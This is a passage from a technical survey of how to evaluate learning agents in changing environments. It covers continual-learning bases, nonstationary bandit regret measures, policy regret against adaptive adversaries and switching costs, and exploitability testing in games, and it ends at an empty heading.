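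Whether a problem is continual also depends on the basis. Suppose somebody rewires the heat pump at unpredictable moments, and the basis contains only the two fixed thermostats, with gains of plus and minus one half. The best agent has to keep switching between them. If we add the learning thermostat to the basis and no available agent does better, the best agent is the learning thermostat itself, which never has to switch to another member. The problem is then no longer continual, although the pump behaves exactly as before. Abel and colleagues prove that almost any continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. But they argue that engineers don't choose a basis freely, since it reflects the network they have the resources to build and train.

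This definition fits novelty better than the usual definition of nonstationarity does. If an environment with fixed rules is too large for any policy the agent can represent, the best agent keeps adjusting to whichever part it is in. Behdin and colleagues rely on this argument, but they accept that some systems don't need to keep adjusting, such as the checkers program that provably solved its game. They also distinguish what the problem requires from the forgetting and loss of plasticity that occur in neural networks as they learn.

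### Bandits and three measures of change

Most mathematical work on changing environments uses a simpler problem called the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. An agent chooses one of $K$ arms at each of $T$ steps and sees only the reward from that arm. Arm $k$ has a mean reward $\mu_t^k$ between 0 and 1 at step $t$. The means can change over time, but in the versions below, the agent's choices do not affect them.

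*Regret* is the gap between what the agent earned and what a chosen comparator would have earned. Static regret compares the agent with the best single arm for the whole run. Dynamic regret compares it with an oracle that knows the best arm at every step. If $A_t$ is the arm the agent plays,

$$R_{\text{static}} = \max_k \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^k - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{A_t}, \qquad R_{\text{dynamic}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_k \mu_t^k - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{A_t}$$

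Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 0.8 per step for 5,000 steps and then 0.2 for another 5,000, while arm 2 always gives 0.5. An agent that plays the arm with the best average since the start will stay on arm 1, because arm 1's average falls to 0.5 only at the last step. The agent's total reward is 5,000, the same as from playing either arm throughout, so its static regret is zero even though it never adapted. The oracle's total is 6,500, so the agent's dynamic regret is 1,500. If both halves were twice as long, the dynamic regret would double. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that one such change can be enough to make regret grow in proportion to $T$ for policies that keep their full history.

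How low dynamic regret can go depends on how much the arms change, which researchers measure in three main ways:

- **Number of changes**, $M$, counts the steps at which any arm's mean changes. The best algorithms keep regret to about $\sqrt{K(M+1)T}$.
- **Total variation**, $V$, adds up the largest change in any arm's mean at each step. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, proved that the best guarantee is about $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.
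- **Changes of best arm**, $S$, counts only the steps at which a different arm becomes the best. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, achieve about $\sqrt{K(S+1)T}$ without telling the algorithm $S$ in advance.

These measures can disagree widely. The table gives each one for three bandits with two arms and 10,000 steps. The number in brackets is the regret that the matching formula allows, ignoring constants and logarithms. "No limit" means that the formula allows at least 10,000, the most any agent could lose.

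| Bandit | Number of changes | Total variation | Changes of best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms paying 0.8 and 0.2 swap once | 1 (200) | 0.6 (490) | 1 (200) |
| Both arms jump up and down together by 0.5 at every step, and arm 1 always pays 0.1 more | 9,999 (no limit) | 5,000 (no limit) | 0 (140) |
| Arm 1 pays 0.5, and arm 2 alternates between 0.5001 and 0.4999 | 9,999 (no limit) | 2 (740) | 9,999 (no limit) |

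In the second bandit, an agent only needs to discover that arm 1 is better, but the problem looks hopeless if the evaluator counts changes or adds up variation. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues make this objection to counting every change. In the third bandit, the best arm changes constantly, yet an agent that always plays arm 1 loses only 0.5 in total. Total variation comes closest to reflecting this, but its formula still allows more than a thousand times the real loss.

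The fractional powers in the formula of Besbes and colleagues come from a simple worst case, given here without the dependence on the number of arms. The run is divided into batches of $\Delta$ steps, and in each batch one randomly chosen arm has a mean reward $\epsilon$ higher than the others. If $\epsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$, the agent can't reliably distinguish the better arm from noise for most of the batch, and it loses about $\epsilon T$ over the run. Each new batch adds about $\epsilon$ to the variation, so $V \approx \epsilon T/\Delta = \epsilon^3 T$. Solving for $\epsilon$ gives a loss of about $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. If $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, so does the loss, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average reward will approach the oracle's.

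Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments*, proved that a bandit agent can't avoid a regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ even when there is no noise and only one change. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, and arm 2 gives 0 but may jump to 1 at some unknown moment in 10,000 steps. The agent loses 0.5 each time it checks arm 2 before the jump, and 0.5 for each step it stays on arm 1 afterward. If it checks every 100 steps, it loses up to 50 from the checks and 50 from the delay in noticing the jump. If it checks every 10 steps or every 1,000, it can lose about 500. An agent that could see both arms' rewards would lose almost nothing. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, similarly finds that low noise makes estimation easier, but the agent must still check arms that may have improved.

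Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, measure how unpredictable the best arm is instead of how often it changes. They use the entropy rate $\bar{H}$ of the sequence of best arms, which is roughly the new information per step needed to describe the sequence. A best arm that alternates on a known schedule changes often but has an entropy rate of zero. Thompson sampling plays each arm with the probability that it is currently the best, given the observations. With $K$ arms and noise level $\sigma$, it loses at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K\bar{H}}$ per step.

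In one of their simulations, two arms shared a fast, erratic drift, and each also had a slower drift of its own. Speeding up the shared drift hardly affected any of the algorithms. They also describe a news site with up to 25 articles on offer, each staying for 17.9 hours on average. Articles leave the list about 25 times in that period, but under their model the best article changes only once or twice. The weakness of this approach is that the agent has to know the statistical process by which the arms change.

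### The arm that pays 0.8

Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, argue that the problem lies in how change is defined. In their example, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Arm 2 has a mean reward of either 0 or 1. At each step, this mean is redrawn with probability $q$, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and otherwise stays the same.

When $q=1$, there is a new toss at every step. We can describe the bandit as nonstationary, with arm 2's mean switching repeatedly between 0 and 1. We can also describe it as stationary, with arm 2 giving a reward of 1 with probability one half at every step, independently of the past. Both descriptions give identical probabilities for everything an agent could see, so no experiment could distinguish them.

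The two descriptions give very different scores. Under the first, the oracle knows each toss, so it plays arm 2 for a reward of 1 half the time and arm 1 for an average of 0.8 otherwise, which averages 0.9 per step. A real agent can't predict the next toss from past ones, so arm 2 would give it 0.5 on average, and it does best by always playing arm 1 for 0.8. The best possible agent therefore has a dynamic regret of $0.1T$, or 1,000 over 10,000 steps. Under the second description, the same agent has zero regret. The three measures of change don't help, because under the first description arm 2's mean and the best arm both change at about half of all steps.

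The same problem arises whenever $q$ is 0.4 or higher. Even an agent that has just seen arm 2 give a reward of 1 can then expect no more than 0.8 from playing it again, since the expected reward is $1-q/2$. The best agent therefore never plays arm 2, and still has a dynamic regret of $0.1T$.

*Weak regret* has the opposite fault. Its comparator is the arm with the best long-run average, which here is arm 1 with 0.8. Suppose $q$ is 0.001, so arm 2 keeps the same mean for about 2,000 steps at a time. An agent that checks arm 2 about every 125 steps, and stays on it while its rewards are high, earns about 0.89 per step. Its weak regret is about $-0.09T$. An agent that never tries arm 2 looks perfect, with a weak regret of zero, but earns about a tenth less than it could. As $q$ approaches zero, the best agent's weak regret approaches $-0.1T$.

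Liu and colleagues propose to define stationarity by what an agent can see. A bandit is *stationary* if, for any sequence of arms, the probabilities of the resulting rewards stay the same whichever distinct steps the agent plays them at. With $q=1$, the bandit is stationary on every description. With $q=0.001$ it is nonstationary, because two consecutive plays of arm 2 almost always pay the same while two plays 10,000 steps apart often don't. They prove that two bandits which give every agent the same experience always fall on the same side of the line. (Probability theorists use "stationary" differently, as Min and Russo point out. In their sense, arm 2's mean follows a stationary process for every value of $q$.)

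The new definition leads to a family of benchmarks:

$$\text{Benchmark}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1,a}\mid \chi_t\big]\Big]$$

Here $R_{t+1,a}$ is the next reward from arm $a$, and $\chi_t$ is whatever the comparator knows. If $\chi_t$ is the next step's reward distribution, the result is dynamic regret. Liu and colleagues suggest using the past rewards of all the arms instead, extended backwards without a starting point. The comparator then knows a great deal about the past but can't foresee a coin toss:

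| Chance of a new toss, $q$ | Dynamic oracle | Best single arm | Comparator that knows past rewards | Best real agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | about 0.89 |

This comparator still has an advantage over the agent because it is given every arm's reward, including those of arms the agent didn't pull. In the earlier example where arm 2 might jump to 1, it would detect the jump without having to pull arm 2. It also requires the evaluator to know the probabilities that govern the changes, and it applies only to bandits that the agent's actions don't influence.

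The choice of description also affects design. Versions of Thompson sampling that try to track arm 2's mean will play arm 2 half the time when $q=1$, since it is the better arm half the time. Their average reward is 0.65 per step instead of 0.8. *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (2026) used simulations to compare a policy that always explored with a version of Thompson sampling that needed statistical evidence before it departed from its default behaviour. When nothing changed, the policy that always explored had about two and a half times the regret of the other. It also had higher average regret across nine kinds of change, 0.054 against 0.039.

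### What dynamic regret is still good for

Liu and colleagues' example shows that a large dynamic regret may be due to the environment rather than the agent. A small one is much easier to interpret, because no agent can earn more on average than the oracle. If dynamic regret grows more slowly than $T$, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible with perfect knowledge of the means. A small static regret does not guarantee this, as the agent that stayed on arm 1 for 10,000 steps shows.

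Dynamic regret also suits an evaluator who can't assign probabilities to the changes. Besbes and colleagues' guarantee covers every sequence of means within the variation budget, including sequences designed to make the algorithm perform badly. Liu and colleagues' benchmark is undefined until someone specifies how likely each change is. For a bandit whose means change with an unknown mixture of fashion, weather and competitors' prices, a worst-case guarantee may be the only kind available.

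When several agents face the same bandit, dynamic regret, weak regret and total reward all rank them in the same order, because the benchmark is a single number that doesn't depend on the agent. The choice of benchmark matters when an evaluator asks whether an agent is good enough, or compares scores from different environments.

Min and Russo agree that the oracle is an unreasonable comparator when the best arm changes too fast to follow. They replace it with a simpler sequence of actions, such as the best sequence with at most $m$ switches, or one that switches only when the current arm falls short by more than a set amount. Their bound then depends on how much information the simpler sequence requires, however erratic the environment is. In the example with $q=1$, a comparator that cannot switch arms plays arm 1 throughout, and the best agent has zero regret against it.

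A change in the environment can increase an agent's regret even when the agent only has to find an arm that is good enough, the setting studied in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026). If the arms never change and at least one meets the target, the total regret can stay below a constant regardless of the length of the run, $T$. With a single change, the best achievable regret grows with $\log T$.

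### Average reward, recovery time and regret over every interval

Other standards emphasise different parts of a run. In the earlier bandit, arm 1's reward drops from 0.8 to 0.2 halfway through, while arm 2's stays at 0.5. One agent might give 20% of its plays to whichever arm it estimates is worse and detect the drop after 20 steps. Another might give 2% and detect the drop after 200 steps.

| Agent | Average reward | Static regret | Dynamic regret | Recovery time | Worst regret over any interval |
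|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the best average since the start | 0.50 | 0 | 1,500 | Never recovers | 1,500 |
| Explores 20% of the time | 0.59 | −896 | 604 | 20 steps | 304 |
| Explores 2% of the time | 0.64 | −1,382 | 118 | 200 steps | 88 |

The agent that explores more does better on *recovery time*, although it loses five times as much. Nearly all of its loss comes from exploring while nothing is changing, which recovery time does not count. The measure also requires a known moment of change and a threshold for recovery, so it has no clear meaning when the arms drift continuously.

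*Average reward* needs no comparator, but it doesn't show what was achievable. In Liu and colleagues' bandit, an average of 0.8 is the best possible when $q=1$ but poor when $q=0.001$. Theorists often average over an infinite future, as Abel and colleagues do in their example. Any finite loss then disappears, so an agent that takes a million steps to recover from the environment's only change scores the same as one that takes ten.

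*Regret over every interval* compares the agent with the best single arm in each interval of the run and reports the worst result, so a long period of good performance can't hide a later collapse. But the comparator can't switch arms within an interval, so the measure partly misses rapid changes in the best arm. Very short intervals demand too much of a bandit agent, because one that checks the other arm every 100 steps can spend nearly all the steps between checks on the wrong arm. A useful measure is how fast the worst regret grows with the length of the interval.

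All of these measures assume that an evaluator can work out what another strategy would have earned. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object that an agent in the real world can't return to its starting point, so even the expected total reward of a policy may be impossible to estimate. They propose judging the agent from the situations it reaches. At each step, the evaluator compares the agent's expected reward over the next $H$ steps with what it would earn if it modified its policies in some systematic way, for example by always using one fixed policy. If no modification in a chosen set would have helped on average in the long run, the agent is *hindsight rational*. If the agent's choices are random enough, the evaluator can estimate the comparison from the agent's own record by importance weighting.

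Bowling and Elelimy concede that this standard can't rank agents, because each agent meets different situations. It can also fail to penalize a disaster. Once a car has driven off a cliff, no change of policy would help it, so only the few steps just before the fall count against it. Over a long enough run, their effect on the average shrinks to zero. Policy regret would count the whole loss, because it lets the comparator's actions lead to different situations.

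## Adversaries that adapt and the meaning of regret

In the previous section's bandits, the arms changed regardless of what the agent did. But a deployed agent may face drivers, traders or attackers who respond to its behaviour. Theorists call whatever sets the agent's losses the *adversary*, even if it is indifferent or friendly, and classify adversaries by how much of the agent's past actions can influence the next loss.

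Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the loss in round $t$ as $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)$, a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on every action $X$ so far. The adversary picks all these functions before the first round. It gives up no power by doing so, because each function can specify a response to every possible history. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, illustrate the weaker types with an investor who holds one stock at a time, and the example extends to the others:

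| What sets the losses | What the next loss can depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random change | The current action and chance | Share prices that follow a fixed random process |
| Oblivious adversary | The current action and the round, in any pattern | A market too large for a small investor's trades to move |
| Adversary with a memory of $m$ rounds | The current action and the $m$ before it | A commission whenever the investor changes stock ($m=1$) |
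| Fully adaptive adversary | Every action so far | A broker who charges higher fees for ever because of one early trade |

A random process that ignores the agent is a special case of an oblivious adversary. An oblivious adversary can also use a sequence designed to defeat a particular algorithm, as long as the sequence doesn't depend on what the agent actually does.

### A comparator that plays in secret

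Ordinary regret, the static regret of the previous section, compares the agent with the best single action $y$. Written for an adversary that may react, it is

$$R_T=\max_y\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\Big]$$

The second term contains the agent's own past actions. It is the loss of somebody who secretly played $y$ in every round while the adversary went on reacting to $X_1, X_2$ and so on. Nobody could do this, so Arora and colleagues see no reason to use it as a standard. Their alternative, *policy regret*, compares the agent with somebody who really played $y$ from the start:

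$$P_T=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

Against an oblivious adversary the two are equal. Against one that remembers a single round, they can already rank agents in opposite orders. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use a version that pays each player 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. Suppose that a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. Over 1,000 rounds:

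| Agent | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Always defects | 201 | 0 | 399 |

The cooperator's ordinary regret is 400 because defecting would have yielded 1,000 if the opponent had kept cooperating. In actual play, the opponent would have responded, and defecting would have yielded 201. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues note that when both players keep their ordinary regret low, their average play converges to mutual defection.

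### One punished move

Arora and colleagues prove that no agent can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Their adversary picks an action that the agent has some chance of playing first. A random pick works too, and makes the proof very short:

1. The adversary picks one of the $k$ available actions at random and calls it $y$. Whatever algorithm the agent uses, its first action is $y$ with probability $1/k$.
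2. The first round costs nothing. Every later round costs 1 if the first action was $y$ and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent does in the meantime.
3. The agent's expected loss is therefore $(T-1)/k$. Somebody who always played a different action would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is $(T-1)/k$, which grows linearly with $T$.
4. No secret change of action would alter any of the losses, because only the real first action counts. The ordinary regret is exactly zero.

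With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the agent's expected policy regret is about 5,000, yet by the ordinary measure it has played perfectly.

An algorithm can also lower its ordinary regret by making the alternatives worse. Arora and colleagues remark that such an algorithm is only learning "to make its competitors look bad". Suppose that after one particular action, the adversary always sets the loss of every action to 1 in the next round. An agent that always plays this action loses 1 in nearly every round. Ordinary regret evaluates the other actions on the same losses, so they also lose 1 in those rounds and the agent's regret stops growing.

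Their last example is EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm that keeps a weight for each arm and plays arm $j$ with a probability $p_j$ proportional to its weight. It then divides the observed loss by the played arm's probability, which is the importance weighting used earlier for old logs, and treats the other arms' losses as zero. EXP3 multiplies arm $j$'s weight by $e^{-\eta\hat\ell_j}$, where $\hat\ell_j$ is the resulting loss estimate for that arm and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Playing an unlikely arm can produce a huge estimate, so EXP3's results vary a lot between runs. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) builds on a variant that reduces this variation by adding a small constant to the probability it divides by.

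An adversary can copy EXP3's calculations and set each arm's loss to the probability that EXP3 currently gives it. EXP3's expected loss in a round is then $\sum_j p_j^2$, which is at least $1/k$. With two arms, its expected loss over 10,000 rounds is at least 5,000. A player who always chose arm 1 would lose far less. In each round, the player would lose $p_1$, and the adversary's copy of EXP3 would estimate that loss as $p_1/p_1=1$. The copy would therefore shrink arm 1's weight by the same factor every round, and the player's loss would shrink with it. If $\eta$ is 0.01, the player's total loss would be only about 70.

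With suitable tuning, EXP3 nevertheless has a proven upper bound of $\sqrt{7Tk\ln k}$, or about 310 here, on its ordinary regret against adaptive adversaries. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues warn that readers easily misunderstand such results. These bounds don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because they concern regret against the secret comparator.

### Holding each action for a block of rounds

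Low policy regret becomes possible if the adversary forgets. Consider an agent that tests its two options against tit-for-tat by alternating between a block of cooperation and an equally long block of defection:

| Length of each block | Average payoff from cooperating | Average payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0 | 1 |
| 2 rounds | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 4 rounds | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 10 rounds | 0.54 | 0.28 |
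| Never switches | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With blocks of one round, the opponent punishes the agent's previous defection whenever the agent cooperates, and rewards its previous cooperation whenever it defects. The data therefore strongly favor defection, which is the wrong choice, and collecting more data doesn't help.

Arora and colleagues turn this into a general method. An algorithm such as EXP3 picks an action, a wrapper repeats it for $\tau$ rounds, and the algorithm receives the average loss as if a single round had passed. If $R(J)$ limits the algorithm's ordinary regret over $J$ rounds, and $\tau$ is greater than $m$, then

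$$P_T\le \tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

The first term arises because the algorithm makes only $T/\tau$ decisions, and each counts $\tau$ times. For EXP3 this term grows as $\sqrt{T\tau}$, which favours short blocks. The second term favours long blocks. It covers the first $m$ rounds of each block, when the adversary still reacts partly to the previous action. From round $m+1$ of a block onwards, the adversary's memory contains only the current action, so the loss is the same as if that action had always been played. If a block is no longer than the memory, no round reaches this state, and the proof fails. The last term covers any rounds left over at the end.

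A block length of about $T^{1/3}$ balances the first two terms and makes both of order $T^{2/3}$. For EXP3 with $k$ actions, the result is $(m+1)(7k\ln k)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, plus smaller terms. The same method gives weaker rates for larger action sets, such as $T^{4/5}$ when the actions fill a continuous region and the losses are convex.

These guarantees require long runs. The agent can run without being given $m$, but the blocks are longer than the memory only if $T$ exceeds $7k\ln k\cdot m^3$. With two actions, that is about 10,000 rounds for a memory of 10 and 10 million for a memory of 100. With a memory of 10 and a million rounds, the bound's main term allows an average regret of 0.23 per round. Cutting that to 0.023 takes a billion rounds.

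An agent that knows $m$ can ignore the first $m$ losses in each block, so the inner algorithm in effect faces an oblivious adversary. In the case Arora and colleagues work out, the regret then grows with $m^{1/3}$ instead of $m$. Against tit-for-tat, blocks of only two rounds give the correct averages of 0.6 and 0.2 if the agent ignores the first round of each block.

The same reasoning applies to a person running a test. If a shop's customers respond to the past month's prices and the shop alternates two pricing rules daily, it measures their response to the mixture. It should instead use each rule in blocks of well over a month and leave the first month of each block out of the score. If the shop doesn't know how long its customers' memory is, it can lengthen the blocks until the results stop changing, though this can't reveal a memory longer than the longest block.

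### Why the rate is no better

Arora and colleagues left open whether another algorithm could achieve regret that grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved that none can, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the adversary is oblivious except for adding a loss of 1 each time the learner changes action.

In an earlier version of the proof, by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, the losses of two actions follow the same random walk, but one is always lower by $T^{-1/3}$. An agent that stays on one action sees only a random walk and can't tell whether it has the better one. It learns by switching, and needs about $T^{2/3}$ switches to detect so small a gap. Switching that often adds about $T^{2/3}$ to its loss in switching charges. If it switches less, it risks losing $T^{-1/3}$ in each of $T$ rounds, which also comes to $T^{2/3}$.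 The random walk in this version can drift without limit, and Dekel and colleagues replaced it with one that stays between 0 and 1.

The rates for the different adversaries, ignoring logarithms, depend on whether the agent sees only its own loss or also what the other actions would have cost in that round:

| Adversary | Agent sees only its own loss | Agent sees every action's loss |
|---|---|---|
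| Oblivious | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Oblivious, with a charge for switching | $T^{2/3}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Memory of two or more rounds | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Fully adaptive | $T$ | $T$ |

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) determines the logarithmic factors for the second row. For a fixed number of arms, the best possible regret is of order $(T/\log T)^{2/3}$, so simple blocks are slightly suboptimal. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times within a block, at random moments, and gives extra weight to the losses just before and after a switch, because the common random walk has had little time to move between them. This weighting would do harm against tit-for-tat, where the loss in the round after a switch is misleading.

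### When the two regrets conflict

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that, against some adversaries, any strategy with low policy regret must have high ordinary regret, and vice versa. Tit-for-tat is one such adversary. With the payoffs above, defecting always earns at least 0.2 more than cooperating if the opponent doesn't react. An agent with low ordinary regret must therefore defect nearly all the time, and it earns about 0.2 per round when it could have earned 0.6.

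The 2018 paper uses a different example. If the agent's last two actions were the same, repeating that action gives a reward of ½ and switching gives 1. If they differed, every action gives 0. Always playing the same action averages ½, the highest possible, but has an ordinary regret of $T/2$. The example needs a small correction, because an agent that plays each action twice in turn (A, A, B, B) also averages ½ and has no ordinary regret. Reducing the reward of 1 to 0.9 removes this exception.

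Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that such adversaries are unusual in practice, where opponents pursue their own interests instead of trying to maximise someone else's regret. They prove that the conflict disappears if both players use *stable* algorithms with low ordinary regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the last few moves it has observed barely affects its choices, which is true of EXP3 but not of tit-for-tat.

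This reassurance is narrower than it sounds. The comparator in the theorem changes only the agent's last $m$ actions before each round, with $m$ much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$. It doesn't cover someone who behaved differently from the start, and against an opponent that learns, that can matter a great deal. In the game below, the first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the opponent's:

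| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Agent plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Playing up always gives the agent a payoff one higher than playing down. If both players run EXP3, the agent learns to play up, the opponent learns to respond with left, and the agent gets about 1 per round. If the agent had always played down, the opponent would have learned to play right, and the agent would have gotten nearly 2 per round. The agent's ordinary regret is low, but its policy regret against always playing down grows linearly.

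### Playing against a known learning rule

In the game above, an agent can do even better by mixing its two actions, playing down slightly more often than up. The opponent still learns to play right, and the agent averages almost 2.5. The best strategy to commit to in this way is called a Stackelberg strategy. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), it is the best possible play against learners with low *swap regret*, who could have gained little by consistently replacing one action with another. Against learners with only low ordinary regret, a player who keeps changing strategy can sometimes earn even more.

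*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that in games where both players can gain, no efficient method can always find a sequence of changes that brings the opponent within a small fixed amount of the best possible payoff per round, unless P = NP. This gives learners only limited protection, because the result concerns the hardest games and an opponent may still profit from a plan that is far from the best.

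A bound on ordinary regret protects a learner in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, use the example of a penalty taker who knows how the goalkeeper learns. Suppose a kick scores exactly when the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. Whatever sides the kicker chose over 10,000 kicks, always diving to the more common one would have saved at least 5,000. If the goalkeeper's ordinary regret is at most 60, the kicker scores at most 5,060 goals, however she adapts. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that within this limit, under certain conditions, her surplus still grows as $\sqrt{T}$, even if the goalkeeper learns from noisy records.

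A secret comparator is also harmless if its loss can't depend on the adversary. Lee and colleagues study a language model that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise replies "I don't know". An adaptive adversary picks the questions, and the system learns the threshold from thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. One available threshold makes the model abstain every time, and its loss is then the same constant whatever the adversary asks. Low ordinary regret therefore means that the system's loss is at most slightly above this known constant, and Lee and colleagues use this to limit how often the model is wrong when it answers.

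### How much can an opponent remember?

The adversary in the impossibility theorem looks artificial because it never forgets and gains nothing by punishing the agent. If real opponents forget, an evaluator could reasonably disregard the theorem and rely on long blocks.

But the adversary only has to store whether the first action was $y$, and ordinary databases keep such facts for years. An adversary with limited memory can also defeat a test. The guarantee for EXP3 doesn't cover an opponent that remembers 100 rounds in any run shorter than about 10 million rounds. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues themselves call the assumption of bounded memory "somewhat stringent".

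An opponent that looks back only one round can still punish a single defection forever. Suppose it cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. If the agent defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, then sees its own defection and defects again, and so on. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that players can carry old information forward in their own actions in this way. They instead require the influence of old events to fade exponentially. If two histories agree on the last $L$ rounds, the probabilities of any action after them may differ only by a factor between $1-\gamma^{L+1}$ and its inverse, for some fixed $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and $L=9$, they differ by at most about 0.1%. The rule also covers histories that have no recent rounds in common ($L=0$), so nothing in the past may turn an action from certain to impossible. The opponent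 in the example breaks the rule because a single defection turns its cooperation from certain to impossible.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that limiting the opponent's memory is not always enough to keep regret low. It studies games with many steps per episode, such as a government setting taxes while citizens decide where to live. Even against an opponent with no memory, regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode if the opponent's behaviour changes arbitrarily over time. Policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is achievable if the opponent has limited memory, follows a fixed rule and responds similarly to similar policies. This is better than $T^{2/3}$ because a fixed rule excludes the drifting losses in Dekel and colleagues' proof.

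*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the $\sqrt{T}$ rate to agents that see only part of the situation. The algorithm again holds each policy for a block of episodes and discards the first few episodes after every change. It ends a block early if the data contradict its model of the opponent. Another version allows the opponent unlimited memory, provided that the influence of old policies decays geometrically.

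Some uses of the term "policy regret" leave out opponents' reactions. In *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances*, Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues (2025) use it for a comparison that recalculates how the shared system would have evolved but keeps the other agents' actions fixed. In a traffic model, this would count how a car's different path changes its own later position, but not how other drivers would have responded.

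Lasting harm doesn't require an opponent with a memory, as the earlier example of the car and the cliff shows. Arora, Dekel and Tewari compare bounded memory to an assumption in earlier work that the environment allows quick recovery from mistakes. An evaluator can often check for quick recovery more easily than for bounded memory, by making a deliberate mistake in a safe setting and measuring how long its effects last.

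## Testing against opponents that learn

The regret bounds in the previous section cover every opponent of a given type, but an evaluator with a finished agent has to test it against particular opponents and then judge how it would do against others. That judgment is hardest when opponents can study the agent and change their play, because a good result may only show that they haven't adapted yet.

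### Exploitability

In a zero-sum game between two players, *exploitability* is how much a policy loses, relative to the value of the game, against the opponent that answers it best. The value is the average payoff a player can guarantee with perfect play. If $u(\pi,b)$ is the average payoff of policy $\pi$ against opponent $b$, and $v$ is the value, then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_b u(\pi,b)$$

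Rock-paper-scissors has a value of zero if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Suppose a pool of opponents plays scissors 80% of the time, paper 10% and rock 10%. A policy of always playing rock averages 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.7 per round. Once the opponents adapt by switching to paper, the policy loses every round.

| Policy | Average against the pool | Average against the best reply | Exploitability |
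|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.70 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | +0.18 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pool ranks these policies in exactly the opposite order to exploitability.

The formula takes the minimum over all opponents, so any single opponent $b'$ gives only a lower bound on exploitability, $v-u(\pi,b')$. An evaluator who tests "always rock" against only rock and scissors sees draws and wins and gets a bound of zero, although the true exploitability is 1, the highest possible.

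Wang, Gleave and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in some small games but not in Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. In large games, evaluators instead train an opponent by reinforcement learning, with the agent as its environment. If the players swap colours, so that the game's value is zero, and the opponent wins 97% of games, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. If the opponent loses, the agent may have no serious weakness, or the training may have been too short or started from the wrong kind of play.

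Training an opponent to exploit an agent takes a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster way to search for situations in which an agent blunders, but this search can't show that it has found them all.

### Ratings and cycles

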